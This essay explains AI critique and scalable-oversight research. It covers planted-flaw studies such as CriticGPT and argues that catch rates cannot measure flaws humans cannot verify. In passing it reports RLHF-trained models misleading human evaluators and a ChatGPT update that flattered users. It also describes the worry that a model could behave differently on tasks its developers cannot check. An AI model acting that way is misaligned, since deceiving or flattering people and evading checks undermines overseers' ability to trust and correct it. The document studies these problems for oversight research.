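# Why experiments with planted flaws cannot test oversight of flaws that humans cannot verify

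## What a critique study is meant to show

In research on AI oversight, a critic is a model that reads a piece of work and identifies its flaws. The work may be a computer program, a summary, a mathematical proof or a research report, and usually another AI model wrote it. Researchers build critics to help people judge such work, and a critique study tests whether a critic does help. The researchers give the critic flawed work, then count how many of the flaws it identifies, or how many a person identifies after reading its comments. Often they plant the flaws themselves so that they know what there is to find.

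The evaluator is the person who judges the work, with or without a critic's help. Some studies use a weaker model in place of that person. Evaluators' mistakes affect more than the work they judge, because developers also use human judgements to train models.

### Training on human judgements

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model to make answers with higher predicted ratings more likely. Human ratings are no longer the only signal. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several others, including grades from AI models, comparison with a reference answer and automatic tests. Each goes wrong in its own way. For example, a model can exploit whatever the tests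 leave out.

RLHF assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) spelled out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Someone who could not write a good program may still be able to tell whether a program works. When this assumption holds, people can train models to do things they could not do themselves. But if they misjudge the work, training rewards the model for whatever persuades them.

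In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models with RLHF and asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. On a reading test, evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, and they could see the model's argument for its choice. On a programming test, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it. In one version of the reading test, the reward model was trained on the votes of ordinary chatbot users. Evaluators' approval in that version rose by 9.4 percentage points after RLHF, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

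On the programming test, acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18.3 points. This result is a little less telling than the reading result because the researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. They instead rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, to imitate evaluators, who mostly wrote a couple of easy tests themselves. The reading experiment did not need this substitute. No one instructed the models to mislead in either experiment.

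Something similar happened in a widely used product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. Among other changes, the update added a reward for users' thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the reward signal that kept flattery in check. Users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. In this case people noticed the problem fairly quickly, because users can recognise flattery.

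### What a critic adds

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) requires that methods for doing this stay reliable even after models reach roughly human-level ability.

A task can be hard to judge only because there is too much material to check. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). METR's small team used AI to read them, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and was still unsure how far to trust the AI's findings. A person could still have opened a transcript and checked a single claim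 about it. Other tasks would be hard to judge however much time people had to read. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of laboratory results implies about the safety of a more capable model.

Leike and colleagues assume that judging work is easier than producing it. The case for critics is that, if so, judging a criticism of the work may be easier still. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which describes an early critic trained for summaries, gives the example of software, where verifying a bug is easier than finding one. The critic can therefore search for flaws, and the evaluator can decide whether they are real. The paper also gives a case where this fails. To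 judge a plan for dealing with climate change, an evaluator may have to settle complex economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about the effects of climate change, so even with the critic's help the evaluator faces a question as hard as the original one.

### Finding, explaining and confirming

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), the paper that introduced OpenAI's code critic CriticGPT, gives a short example. ChatGPT was asked to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path only if the file is inside the folder `/safedir`. Its solution checked whether the file's full path starts with the folder's name. This check looks right and works for most files, but it only compares characters, so the function would also open `/safedir_private/passwords.txt`, which is in a different folder whose name starts with `/safedir`.

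Finding the flaw means locating it without being prompted. Competent people miss this flaw. NVD's *CVE-2025-53110 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, records the same kind of mistake in published software that gives AI models access to a user's files.

Explaining the flaw is a separate step. CriticGPT's comment identified the faulty check, described how users could bypass it with similarly named directories or symlinks (folder entries that point to a file elsewhere), and recommended a different function for comparing paths. Some explanations are easier to use than others. OpenRewrite's *Partial path traversal vulnerability*, a documentation page for a code-repair tool, explains the problem in one line: `/usr/outnot` passes a test for `/usr/out`, although it is not inside that folder.

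Confirming means establishing that a flaw someone has pointed out is real. Given OpenRewrite's line, an evaluator can do this without training in security. They make a folder called `/safedir2`, put a file in it and try to open the file with the function. If it opens, the criticism is sound. This test settles only the claim it checks. The remark about symlinks needs a separate test, and so does the recommended replacement. The replacement compares path names without following links, so it blocks the similarly named folder but may still let a symlink through unless the program resolves links first.

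*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu et al., 2026) uses the term "witness" for evidence like the file in `/safedir2`. A witness is an object that certifies an error and that someone can check against a short excerpt of the work. A counterexample to a step in a proof is another example. Few readers could certify that a 50-page proof is valid throughout, but many could check whether one disputed step follows from the step before. A checker with a fixed budget of effort marks each witness as upheld, rejected or unresolved. An upheld witness shows that the answer is wrong. If no critic produces one, the answer has survived scrutiny but may still be wrong. The scheme also requires that the checker never uphold an invalid witness, and human evaluators are not guaranteed to meet that condition.

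Some criticisms would stay unresolved however clearly the critic explained them. The verification ceiling is the limit beyond which a given group of people cannot confirm a flaw even when someone points it out and explains it. The ceiling depends on who is judging, with what tools and for how long. A security engineer's ceiling for code is higher than a history student's, and the student's rises once they can run the program. The `/safedir` flaw is below both. McAleese and colleagues note that complex bugs in real software, which they did not investigate, can spread across many lines and may be hard to localise or explain. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written safety research to be even harder to check, perhaps depending on arguments that no human can evaluate, and an error in such an argument would be above everyone's ceiling.

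### Why a study needs a reference

The reference is whatever a study treats as the truth about whether a flaw is real. Suppose a study has no reference, and evaluators accept eight in ten of a critic's comments. Researchers could not tell from that figure whether the critic is usually right or just good at producing plausible complaints.

The file-access check shows how alike a true critique and a false one can look. GitHub's code-scanning documentation page *Partial path traversal vulnerability* recommends ending the permitted folder's name with a slash before comparing, because `/safedir_private` starts with `/safedir` but not with `/safedir/`. The comment "a similarly named folder gets past this check" is therefore true of the program without the slash and false of the one with it, though it sounds equally expert in both cases. An evaluator who doesn't run either program will probably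 accept both comments or reject both.

Saunders and colleagues ran into this difficulty when their evaluators accepted more criticisms with the critic's help than without it. The help might have led evaluators to real flaws, or it might have persuaded them to accept invalid criticisms. To find out which, the researchers needed some summaries whose flaws were already known.

Cross-examining the critic is a poor substitute for validating its claims independently. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of how AI models go wrong when they assess security flaws, describes how a model questioned about an attack route it has made up tends to defend the route with a more elaborate story. The survey recommends judging a model by whether others can independently validate its claims. Wen and colleagues depended on independent validation too. To count the wrong answers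 that evaluators accepted, they needed an answer key from readers with no time limit and, for each program, an average of 34 tests.

Four kinds of reference are in use:

- The planter's record is a note of what error someone put into the work on purpose, and where.
- Experts can rule on a claimed flaw when they know more about the subject than the evaluators do.
- Mechanical checks, such as software tests and proof checkers, give a verdict that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the criticism.
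- Later events, such as a failure in use, can settle a claim that nobody could settle when the critic made it.

### Three questions about a critic

Anyone who plans to rely on critics for hard work most needs to know what a critic's success on flaws that people can confirm implies about its performance on flaws that they cannot. The answer depends partly on which of three things the researchers set out to learn.

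A critique study may be meant to show whether a critic helps evaluators find flaws that they can confirm for themselves. The critic's help then consists of saving them search and attention. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) quotes people who graded AI agents on web browser tasks. One had given an agent credit for a set of services, but after reading an AI judge's objection, went back to the screenshots and saw that none of the services appeared there. This is one grader's recollection and gives no success rate, but it shows how critics are supposed to help. The objection led the grader to check the screenshots, and the grader changed their mind because of what the screenshots showed, not because the judge said so.

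A more ambitious aim is to learn whether a critic helps non-experts reach the judgement that experts would reach. In this design, known as sandwiching, the flaws are ones that experts can verify and non-experts cannot, and the experts' judgement serves as the reference. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who ask a model for software and cannot reliably check what they get. A non-expert in such a study may reach the right verdict without confirming anything, for example by questioning a model repeatedly and watching whether its answers stay consistent, a method Bowman and colleagues mention. Success of this kind is evidence that the non-expert's trust was well placed, but not that they understood the flaw.

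The last possibility is that a critic helps where no human can judge the work. Bowman and colleagues' eventual goal is to have methods that earn enough justified confidence to work without the experts, including where AI systems outperform the best of them. No person can serve as the reference in that case. Waiting for mistakes to be discovered may not be safe either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that later research corrects errors in most fields, whereas an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned system before anyone catches the mistake. One alternative they discuss is training AI systems on tasks that people can check and relying on the skill to carry over to tasks beyond people's ability to check. Developers would have to predict whether it carries over, because they cannot directly measure performance on those tasks.

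## How flaws are planted and scored

To test a critic with a planted flaw, researchers choose a piece of work, insert the flaw and write a description of it. They then collect critiques from models or people who have not seen the description, and check each critique against it. The catch rate is the share of planted flaws that the critics identify.

Two OpenAI studies established the method, both with models that are now old. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained GPT-3-type language models to imitate summaries and critiques written by people. The same model wrote summaries and criticised them. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT by training a GPT-4 model with RLHF on people's ratings of critiques. They compared it with ChatGPT, which they simply instructed to write critiques. Researchers now often have a model carry out some of the steps, but the steps themselves have hardly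 changed.

### Why researchers plant flaws

Evaluators in the 2022 study criticised 54% of the model-written summaries without the critic's help and 78% with it, and they gave lower ratings when they had help. The critic could have produced these results by pointing out real flaws or by making invalid complaints, so Saunders and colleagues used summaries with planted flaws to "break this symmetry". They knew at least one valid criticism of each of these summaries, because its writer had deliberately included a flaw.

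McAleese and colleagues planted bugs for more practical reasons. They needed people to compare critiques of code, both to train CriticGPT and to test it. People comparing two critiques of ordinary code may prefer the better written one. They may also struggle to tell whether an obscure claim is correct, and may not notice an important bug that both critiques missed. Much ordinary code also has no severe bug, so critiques of it are less useful for training. When a bug has been planted, the people comparing critiques know there is a serious bug to find and can see which critique found it. But this doesn't help them judge an obscure claim about another part of the program.

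### Choosing the work

The 2022 study used short summaries, each answering a question about one aspect of a text, such as the tension in a story or the history of a church. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles, mostly news. For the experiment with evaluators, the researchers chose longer passages, about 2,000 to 3,800 tokens, because they expected help to make more difference there. McAleese and colleagues took requests and answers from OpenAI's training data for ChatGPT. They kept answers that were at least half Python code and gave the critics only the largest block of code from each.

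The work that flaws are planted in usually has flaws of its own, which can distort the score. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had models insert errors into machine-learning papers, producing 713 paper-error pairs. If a paper already contained a serious mistake, a critic might report that one and get no credit for it. The researchers therefore used only papers that a leading conference had accepted after peer review, which makes serious mistakes less likely but does not rule them out. They also chose recent papers, because a model that had seen the original in training might remember the correct version instead of working out what was wrong.

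A different design makes the original's own flaws matter less. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) write two proposals for a published machine-learning experiment, one faithful and one with a planted flaw. The model under test must pick the sounder one. The original can be imperfect, as long as the planted flaw makes the other version worse. The drawback is that the model only has to choose between two versions, whereas a critic at work gets a single version and has to find the problem in it.

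### Inserting the flaw

In the 2022 study, one person wrote both an honest summary and a misleading one for the same question. The instructions asked for a severe flaw that made the misleading summary clearly wrong but that readers would take a long time to recognise. A writer could contradict a hard-to-find part of the text or leave out an important detail that was easy to overlook.

One of the published examples is about the duties of two institutions in Azerbaijan. In the honest summary, the Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents criminal offences "by the police service and ministry staff". In the misleading version, the writer changed the police service to judges. To make a change like this on purpose, the writer has to know what the passage says about the ministry and that the new sentence differs from it.

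Contractors planted the bugs in the 2024 study by editing code that ChatGPT had written, which McAleese and colleagues call tampering. To keep the bugs subtle, each contractor was supposed to check that a critic missed the new bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule but found that it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for themselves and for the critics.

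The rule mainly removes bugs that the critic catches almost every time. If a critic has a 90% chance of catching a bug on each of three independent attempts, it will still miss the bug at least once 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), and the bug will qualify. The rule also selects bugs that are hard for a particular critic. The researchers replaced the contractors' critic twice, so much of the training data was hard for ChatGPT and much of it was hard for an early CriticGPT. When two critics are compared on bugs that one of them was used to select, that critic starts at a disadvantage.

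A planted flaw can also be recognizable as planted, for example because the style changes. McAleese and colleagues checked for this by training separate models to tell edited code from unedited code. Small models did poorly, which suggests that the edits left no obvious trace.

Today a model often plants the flaws. Ebadian and colleagues have a model choose a flaw from a list of facts about the experiment and then edit the proposal to include it. The median proposal is about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changes 2% of the text, about 20 words. Automatic checks reject an edit if it matches another version of the experiment in the paper, if it would not change what the experimenters do, if a reader would need the original paper to detect the flaw, or if the wording reveals which version was altered. The researchers also drop pairs that a group of models solved in both orders, which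 leaves 1,858 pairs.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) worked with Claude to plant 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Models found nearly all the errors in the first set, so Litvak began deleting text as well as altering it. One deletion removed the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main outcome measure. Only seven errors escaped every system tested, and all seven were deletions.

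Even when a model plants the flaw, a person still has to understand it to confirm that it is a flaw. Ebadian and colleagues asked people with graduate training in computer science or machine learning to review a sample of the pairs, and estimate from this review that 86% of the pairs are valid (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%). In the other 14%, or about 260 pairs, the reference may be wrong, and a model that disagrees with it may be right. Claude Opus 5 failed to pick the original in both orders on 22% of pairs, and some of those failures may be faults in the test. Litvak spot-checked the psychology errors without verifying all 100 by hand, and accepts that a few may not be errors.

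### Describing the flaw

In the 2022 study, the person who wrote a misleading summary also wrote the criticism they intended others to make, usually one per summary. For the Azerbaijan summary, the criticism was that the passage doesn't indicate that the ministry has any jurisdiction over judges. In the 2024 study, contractors explained each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.

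Describing a flaw takes more understanding than inserting one. A contractor could break a program by changing a symbol at random and see that it no longer worked, without knowing why. To describe the flaw usefully, they must know what the code should have done and how the change prevents it.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) contains a good example of a flaw description. Researchers planted eight defects in a data analysis, five in both the written plan and the finished notebook and three only in the notebook. Twenty people then looked for problems. One defect was that the analysis, which was meant to study who adopted the AI assistant Copilot, dropped every row with no days of Copilot use. According to the description, those rows are the comparison group, dropping them removes 519 of 10,500 rows, and nobody can calculate an adoption rate without them. With this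 much detail, a scorer could recognise the flaw even if a participant worded it quite differently, for instance by objecting that the analysis only includes people who already use the tool. If the description were only "wrong filtering of the data", a complaint about any other filter might count as a catch.

### Collecting the critiques

Saunders and colleagues assigned six evaluators to each question. Each question had three summaries: one by the model, one by an honest writer and one by a misleading writer. Each summary went to one evaluator with help and one without. The evaluators had not seen the passage before, had no time limit, and wrote as many different criticisms as they could think of.

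Evaluators with help also saw eight comments from the critic, minus any duplicates, with those it predicted to be most helpful at the top. They could adopt a comment as their own criticism and then edit it. They edited only 15.3% of the comments they adopted, leaving the rest in the model's words. Adopting a comment suggests that an evaluator found it convincing, but it does not show how carefully they checked it against the passage.

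The contractors who reviewed code in 2024 were better equipped than a typical user. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%, usually because the text was not in English or the task was broken.

### Matching critiques to the description

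Someone then has to decide whether a critique names the planted flaw. In the 2022 study, the writer of the misleading summary did this by reading the other evaluators' criticisms and checking whether any covered that flaw.

The Azerbaijan example shows why this takes judgement. An evaluator without help missed the change and complained that the summary left out some duties. An evaluator with help adopted the critic's comment that the ministry "is not responsible for preventing criminal offenses by the judges and ministry staff". This comment denies the false claim about judges, but it also denies the claim about ministry staff, which was in the honest summary too. A scorer could count the comment as a catch or, more strictly, as half right, and has to know which half of the sentence was false to decide.

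McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a form with a scale from 1 to 7. With the description of the bug in front of them, contractors rated whether a critique had pointed out that particular problem: 1 meant that it had definitely missed it, 4 that they were unsure, and 7 that it had definitely included it. The rest of the form covered what a comparison with the description cannot settle:

- whether the critique missed any clear and severe problems
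- whether it contained a nitpick
- whether it contained a fake problem
- how concise it was
- how good it was overall compared with the others

Contractors saw four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who or what had written each, and explained their ratings in writing. When collecting training data, the researchers had the person who planted the bug compare the critiques. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT, explains that this person could easily tell when a critique had caught the bug. One of the four critiques was the planter's own description of the bug, and planters tended to rate it more highly than independent raters did. For the evaluation, the researchers made sure that no contractor rated their own critique.

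Contractors agreed with each other more often about whether a critique included the planted bug than about the other questions on the form. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better for real, poorly rated answers with no described bug, but agreed considerably more on code with a planted bug and a description of it. This is one of the main practical benefits of planting. Contractors who have a description mostly need to see whether two pieces of text are about the same problem, instead of working out whether a criticism is right. Their agreement does not show that the description is correct, though, because two people who trusted the same mistaken description would also agree.

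Models now do much of the matching too. Ebadian and colleagues used a model to check whether correct choices were lucky guesses. For pairs where a model had picked the sounder proposal in only one of the two orders, they gave a separate model the first model's reasoning and a description of the flaw. The more capable models had identified the planted flaw in their reasoning in more than 86% of these cases. Litvak also used a model to match comments to planted errors, but an early version of the matching was too simplistic, and Litvak checked only a few of the later results. In the Copilot study, one of the researchers matched by hand and tied each catch to words the participant had written. This took some care for the plan, because participants had edited AI-written text and the AI's words could not count as theirs.

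Xi and colleagues avoid much of this judgement by scoring only whether a model locates the error. The model lists the excerpts it ranks as most likely to contain an error, and it succeeds if one of them contains the planted error. This scoring takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but a model can succeed by picking the right excerpt for the wrong reason.

### What the two studies found

The critic in the 2022 study helped evaluators find planted flaws without noticeably reducing the evaluators' accuracy. The table gives the results for misleading summaries, with ranges of one standard error.

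| Result for misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaws found | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Criticisms that the writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Valid criticisms per summary that the writer had not intended | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

The gain of 18 percentage points is about two and a half times its standard error, if the two groups' errors are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Even with help, evaluators missed more than half of the intended flaws. The increase in valid criticisms of unintended flaws is small enough to be due to chance.

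The valid shares of 71% and 73% are similar, but evaluators with help made more criticisms in total, so they must also have made more invalid ones. Dividing the number of valid criticisms by the valid share gives the total, and subtracting the valid ones leaves roughly 0.4 invalid criticisms per summary with help and 0.2 without.

Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that they had no robust, objective way to establish whether a summary or a critique was good. They relied on people who already made mistakes and who would become less reliable on harder tasks. When these people compared critiques, they agreed only about 75% of the time. The researchers also warn that the task was easy and that the critic's help might not produce the same gains on harder ones. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI's account of the study for a general audience, says a summary takes only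 about ten minutes to evaluate. The planted flaws were hard to notice, but someone who had read the passage carefully could confirm them.

In the 2024 study, ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did, and CriticGPT caught more than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' reviews to find out why they did worse. The main reason was that contractors made fewer comments. They also sometimes lacked specialist knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard. The researchers think some people could certainly beat these models, but describe the contractors as representative of those whose judgements OpenAI used for training.

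The researchers compared models of several sizes to estimate how much the training had helped. Larger models missed fewer planted bugs even without critic training. Extending that trend, they estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times more computing power in pretraining, the initial stage of learning from large amounts of text, to match CriticGPT. They call this extrapolation naive. It also applies only to planted bugs, which made up most of CriticGPT's training data. Natural bugs, which arise unintentionally, are a separate test.

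### False alarms and the claims nobody planted

A false alarm is a claimed flaw that is not real. A critic can raise its catch rate by making more claims, since a longer list is more likely to include the planted flaw. In the tests by Xi and colleagues, GPT-5, the best of five models from 2025, found 19.2% of the planted errors when it could name three excerpts and 39.1% when it could name ten. Similarly, in an early trial by Saunders and colleagues, evaluators found an average of 0.74 criticisms per summary without help, 1.06 when they saw four comments from the critic and 1.31 when they saw eight.

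McAleese and colleagues found that models which invented more bugs were also more likely to catch real ones. They made this trade-off adjustable with a search procedure that generates 28 candidate critiques and scores each one with the reward model from CriticGPT's training, plus a bonus for every passage of code the critique comments on. A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which cover more real problems but also contain more spurious ones. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training data, and it was too expensive to run the whole training process separately for each one. Contractors working with CriticGPT reported fewer invented bugs than the model did alone, because they often deleted its comments.

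The right setting depends on how much harm a false alarm does. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI code reviewer. It calculates the value of a comment by multiplying the chance that the comment is correct by the loss it would prevent, then subtracting the effort of checking it and the expected harm of a false alarm. Suppose a real bug would take an hour to fix later, checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another five. A comment with a 50% chance of being right then saves 17.5 minutes on average (30 − 10 − 2.5), while one with a 10% chance loses 8.5 minutes (6 − 10 − 4.5). For programmers' everyday use, the team accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in return for fewer false alarms, since people stop using a tool that wastes their time. For automatic checks while a model is in training, they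 prefer to catch as much as possible.

To measure false alarms, someone has to judge every claim in a critique, including claims unrelated to the planted flaw, which the flaw's description doesn't cover. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and made 512 comments, so most of its comments were about something else. These could be false alarms or real problems in the original papers. Litvak did not measure which, and doing so would require experts to verify each comment by hand. More comments did not always mean more catches. The same model with its extra reasoning turned off made 704 comments and caught 66 errors.

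One of the published CriticGPT examples shows the work involved. The critic reviewed a short encryption program and made two specific complaints. The first was that the program used a name for its encryption library that could clash with an older, insecure library. The second was that it threw away a tag that would let the recipient detect whether someone had altered the message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the complaints is a hallucinated bug, but don't say which. Anyone who knows what the tag is for can easily accept the second complaint. To judge the first, a reader needs to know how the two libraries name their components and whether that creates a risk in practice.

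The person who planted the flaw is not always a good judge of the other claims. The Azerbaijan summary also listed protecting ordinary citizens among the duties of the Prosecutor's Office. The honest version included this phrase too, and an evaluator who read that version objected that the passage mentions no such duty. The same objection to the misleading version would not have counted as finding the intended flaw, and the writer, who had included the phrase in good faith, would have decided whether the objection was valid.

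Tests that use known flaws have the same limit even when nobody planted the flaws. Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer on problems that people had already confirmed in OpenAI's own code, and varied how long it could work. If the reviewer reported something new when it had more time, the test could not show whether the finding was correct unless a person checked it.

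## What a high catch rate leaves untested

Some of a critic's claims may concern flaws that no person could confirm. A planted-flaw study gives no direct evidence about such flaws, however large it is, because of the way researchers put the reference together:

1. Researchers add a planted flaw to the reference only if whoever planted it can say what is wrong and why.
2. Someone who can say this can also confirm the flaw when a critic points it out.
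3. So every flaw in the reference is one that somebody can confirm.
4. Researchers calculate the catch rate from the flaws in the reference and no others.
5. So the catch rate measures how well the critic does on flaws that somebody can confirm. How well it does on the rest is a separate question.

Planting a flaw is useful because the person who plants it knows what it is (step 1). If the people who wrote the misleading summaries had not known which part was false, Saunders and colleagues would have had no correct answer to compare results against.

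Checking the reference set of planted flaws narrows it further. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tests AI systems that review research papers. The researchers inserted errors such as flipped signs, circular arguments and misread results into papers, then audited 40 of the errors by hand. They judged 33 to be valid, 2 not to be errors and 5 to be ambiguous. An ambiguous case may be a matter of taste or a real flaw that the auditors could not establish. A careful researcher would drop all seven, which would make the reference set more accurate but leave it with fewer flaws that are hard to confirm.

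The "somebody" in step 3 does not have to be the evaluator. An expert can plant a flaw that the evaluators could not confirm, so a study can test oversight of flaws beyond what the evaluators can verify, but not beyond what the expert can verify.

Litvak gives an example from medicine of work that might be beyond anyone's ability to verify. Doctors can remember a rule that defines diabetes by a threshold on one blood measure, A1C. A more accurate description might combine dozens of measures, and the standard of care would then be a calculation over all of them. Someone could plant an error in the simple rule by raising the threshold, and could say which patients doctors would now miss. They could also change a number in the larger calculation, but to know that this made it worse, they would need to know the right number or wait to see what happened to patients.

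### How far the overall rate can differ

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Consider all the natural flaws in some body of work, and let

- *u* be the share of them that nobody can confirm
- *v* be the critic's catch rate on the confirmable ones
- *w* be its catch rate on the rest
- *c* be its catch rate on all of them together.

Then

c = (1 − u)v + uw

Suppose *u* is 0.3 and *v* is 0.8. The confirmable flaws contribute 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to *c*. The others contribute 0.3*w*, which is 0 if the critic misses all of them and 0.3 if it catches all of them. So *c* could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.86.

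Planting more flaws doesn't narrow this range. With 100 planted flaws, the standard error of *v* is 4 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is 0.4 points. The researchers would then know *v* very accurately, but none of the 10,000 flaws would tell them anything about *w*. The width of the range is always equal to *u*, as these figures for a critic with *v* = 0.8 show:

| Share nobody can confirm (*u*) | Lowest possible *c* | Highest possible *c* |
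|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

All of this assumes that the critic does equally well on planted flaws and on natural flaws that people can confirm. Researchers have to check that assumption separately.

The value of 0.3 for *u* is made up. To measure *u*, researchers would have to count the real flaws that nobody can confirm, and they have no way of recognising one. Litvak discusses a method for a related problem, estimating how common each type of error is in real papers. If AI systems catch 10% of the planted errors of some type, the method assumes they also catch 10% of the real ones, so five reported errors would imply fifty. Litvak expects this to fail for types that no system can catch, since there are no reported errors to multiply. The method cannot be used at all for unconfirmable flaws, because nobody can plant a sample of them to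 find out what share the systems catch.

*Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) gives an argument, about AI alignment research, that *u* is small, at least in research. (Leike is a co-author of both OpenAI critic studies.) If research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, people with good ideas could not convince anyone else of them. Their colleagues would have to come up with the same ideas independently, which is not how research usually goes.

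This is a fair point about ideas that people have had and passed on, but people were able to evaluate them, so those ideas are a biased sample of what an AI system might produce. Leike hopes AI will do research whose flaws people could confirm if someone pointed them out. The same talk describes one of the core difficulties as knowing whether a given proposal is research of this kind.

Without measuring *w*, one can only guess at it. It might be close to *v*, because a critic that is good at noticing when a conclusion doesn't follow may still notice this when the argument is too long or too strange for people. But a flaw that no expert could confirm is probably harder than average for the critic too. Leike also worries that a model could learn better than its developers which tasks they can check, and behave differently on the others. Such a model could have a high *v* and a very low *w*,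 and its catch rate on planted flaws would not reveal the low *w*.

### Real flaws that count as false alarms

The same limit affects false alarm counts. Suppose two critics each make ten claims about a piece of work. The evaluators count a claim as real if they can confirm it and as a false alarm if they cannot.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws that the evaluators can confirm | 6 | 6 |
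| Real flaws that they cannot confirm | 2 | 0 |
| Invented flaws | 2 | 4 |
| Measured precision | 60% | 60% |
| True precision | 80% | 60% |

Precision is the share of a critic's reported flaws that are real. The two critics get the same score, although critic A is right about eight flaws and critic B about six, because critic A's two extra flaws are counted as if it had made them up.

Suppose critic A's developers try to raise its measured precision. If the critic stops making its two invented claims, its measured precision rises from 60% to 75%, or six out of eight. The same rise occurs if it instead stops reporting the two real flaws that nobody can confirm. The developers cannot tell which change has happened, although the first makes the critic better and the second makes it worse.

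This matters most when the ratings are also the training signal. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT on ratings from contractors, whom they told to favour critiques that were accurate and avoided nitpicks. Contractors saw substantially fewer nitpicks and inventions in CriticGPT's critiques than in ChatGPT's. Most of that reduction is probably a real improvement. But since contractors can struggle to check obscure claims, nobody could tell from the ratings whether CriticGPT had also learned to leave out some true ones. If it had, training would have lowered *w* without changing *v*.

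Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping unresolved claims separate from rejected ones, as Marro and colleagues do. If the evaluators disproved critic A's two inventions, its precision would be between 60% and 80%, depending on how many of its two unresolved claims were correct. If they disproved all four of critic B's, its precision would be exactly 60%. The two critics' scores would no longer be identical, but critic A's exact precision would still be unknown.

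### Leike's case for tampering

In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) sees planted flaws as a way to measure progress on tasks where two other ways of measuring whether oversight works are unavailable. The first is to hire people who know more than the evaluators, but eventually there will be nobody better to hire. The second is to see how things turn out, for example by running a program. For many questions, researchers have no good way to do this, and for some they would not want to. One of Leike's examples is whether a human came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent.

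Researchers can plant a flaw by altering an answer, or a record of what an agent did, even if they don't know how good the original was, because the altered version is most likely worse.

Suppose a model has written a 300-page safety analysis that no team of people can grade as a whole. An engineer who understands one calculation, on page 40, changes a plus sign to a minus sign. However many flaws the analysis already had, it now has one more, so the researchers know which version is worse without having graded either. They can show one version, chosen at random, to evaluators with and without a critic's help and compare how often each group finds the planted flaw. In a 2023 talk, Leike described this randomised trial as the one idea to take away.

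The label is only "most likely" correct because the edit might not introduce a flaw. If the plus sign was already a mistake, the engineer has corrected it by accident. The less people understand the original, the harder it is to rule this out.

Tampering therefore lets researchers test a critic on work that is too hard to grade. This is useful because a critic that finds bugs in a 20-line program may get lost in a 300-page analysis. But people can still confirm the planted flaw on page 40. The trial measures whether the critic can find the kind of flaw an engineer understands when the material around it is too complex for anyone to fully understand. The other *n* flaws are not scored, and some may be flaws that nobody could confirm.

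Leike warns that the distribution of planted flaws matters a lot and that it is difficult to make them natural. One way they can be unnatural is in their location. In the safety analysis, the engineer chose page 40 because they could follow it. If page 200 is incomprehensible, no one will plant a flaw there, although one could easily occur there naturally.

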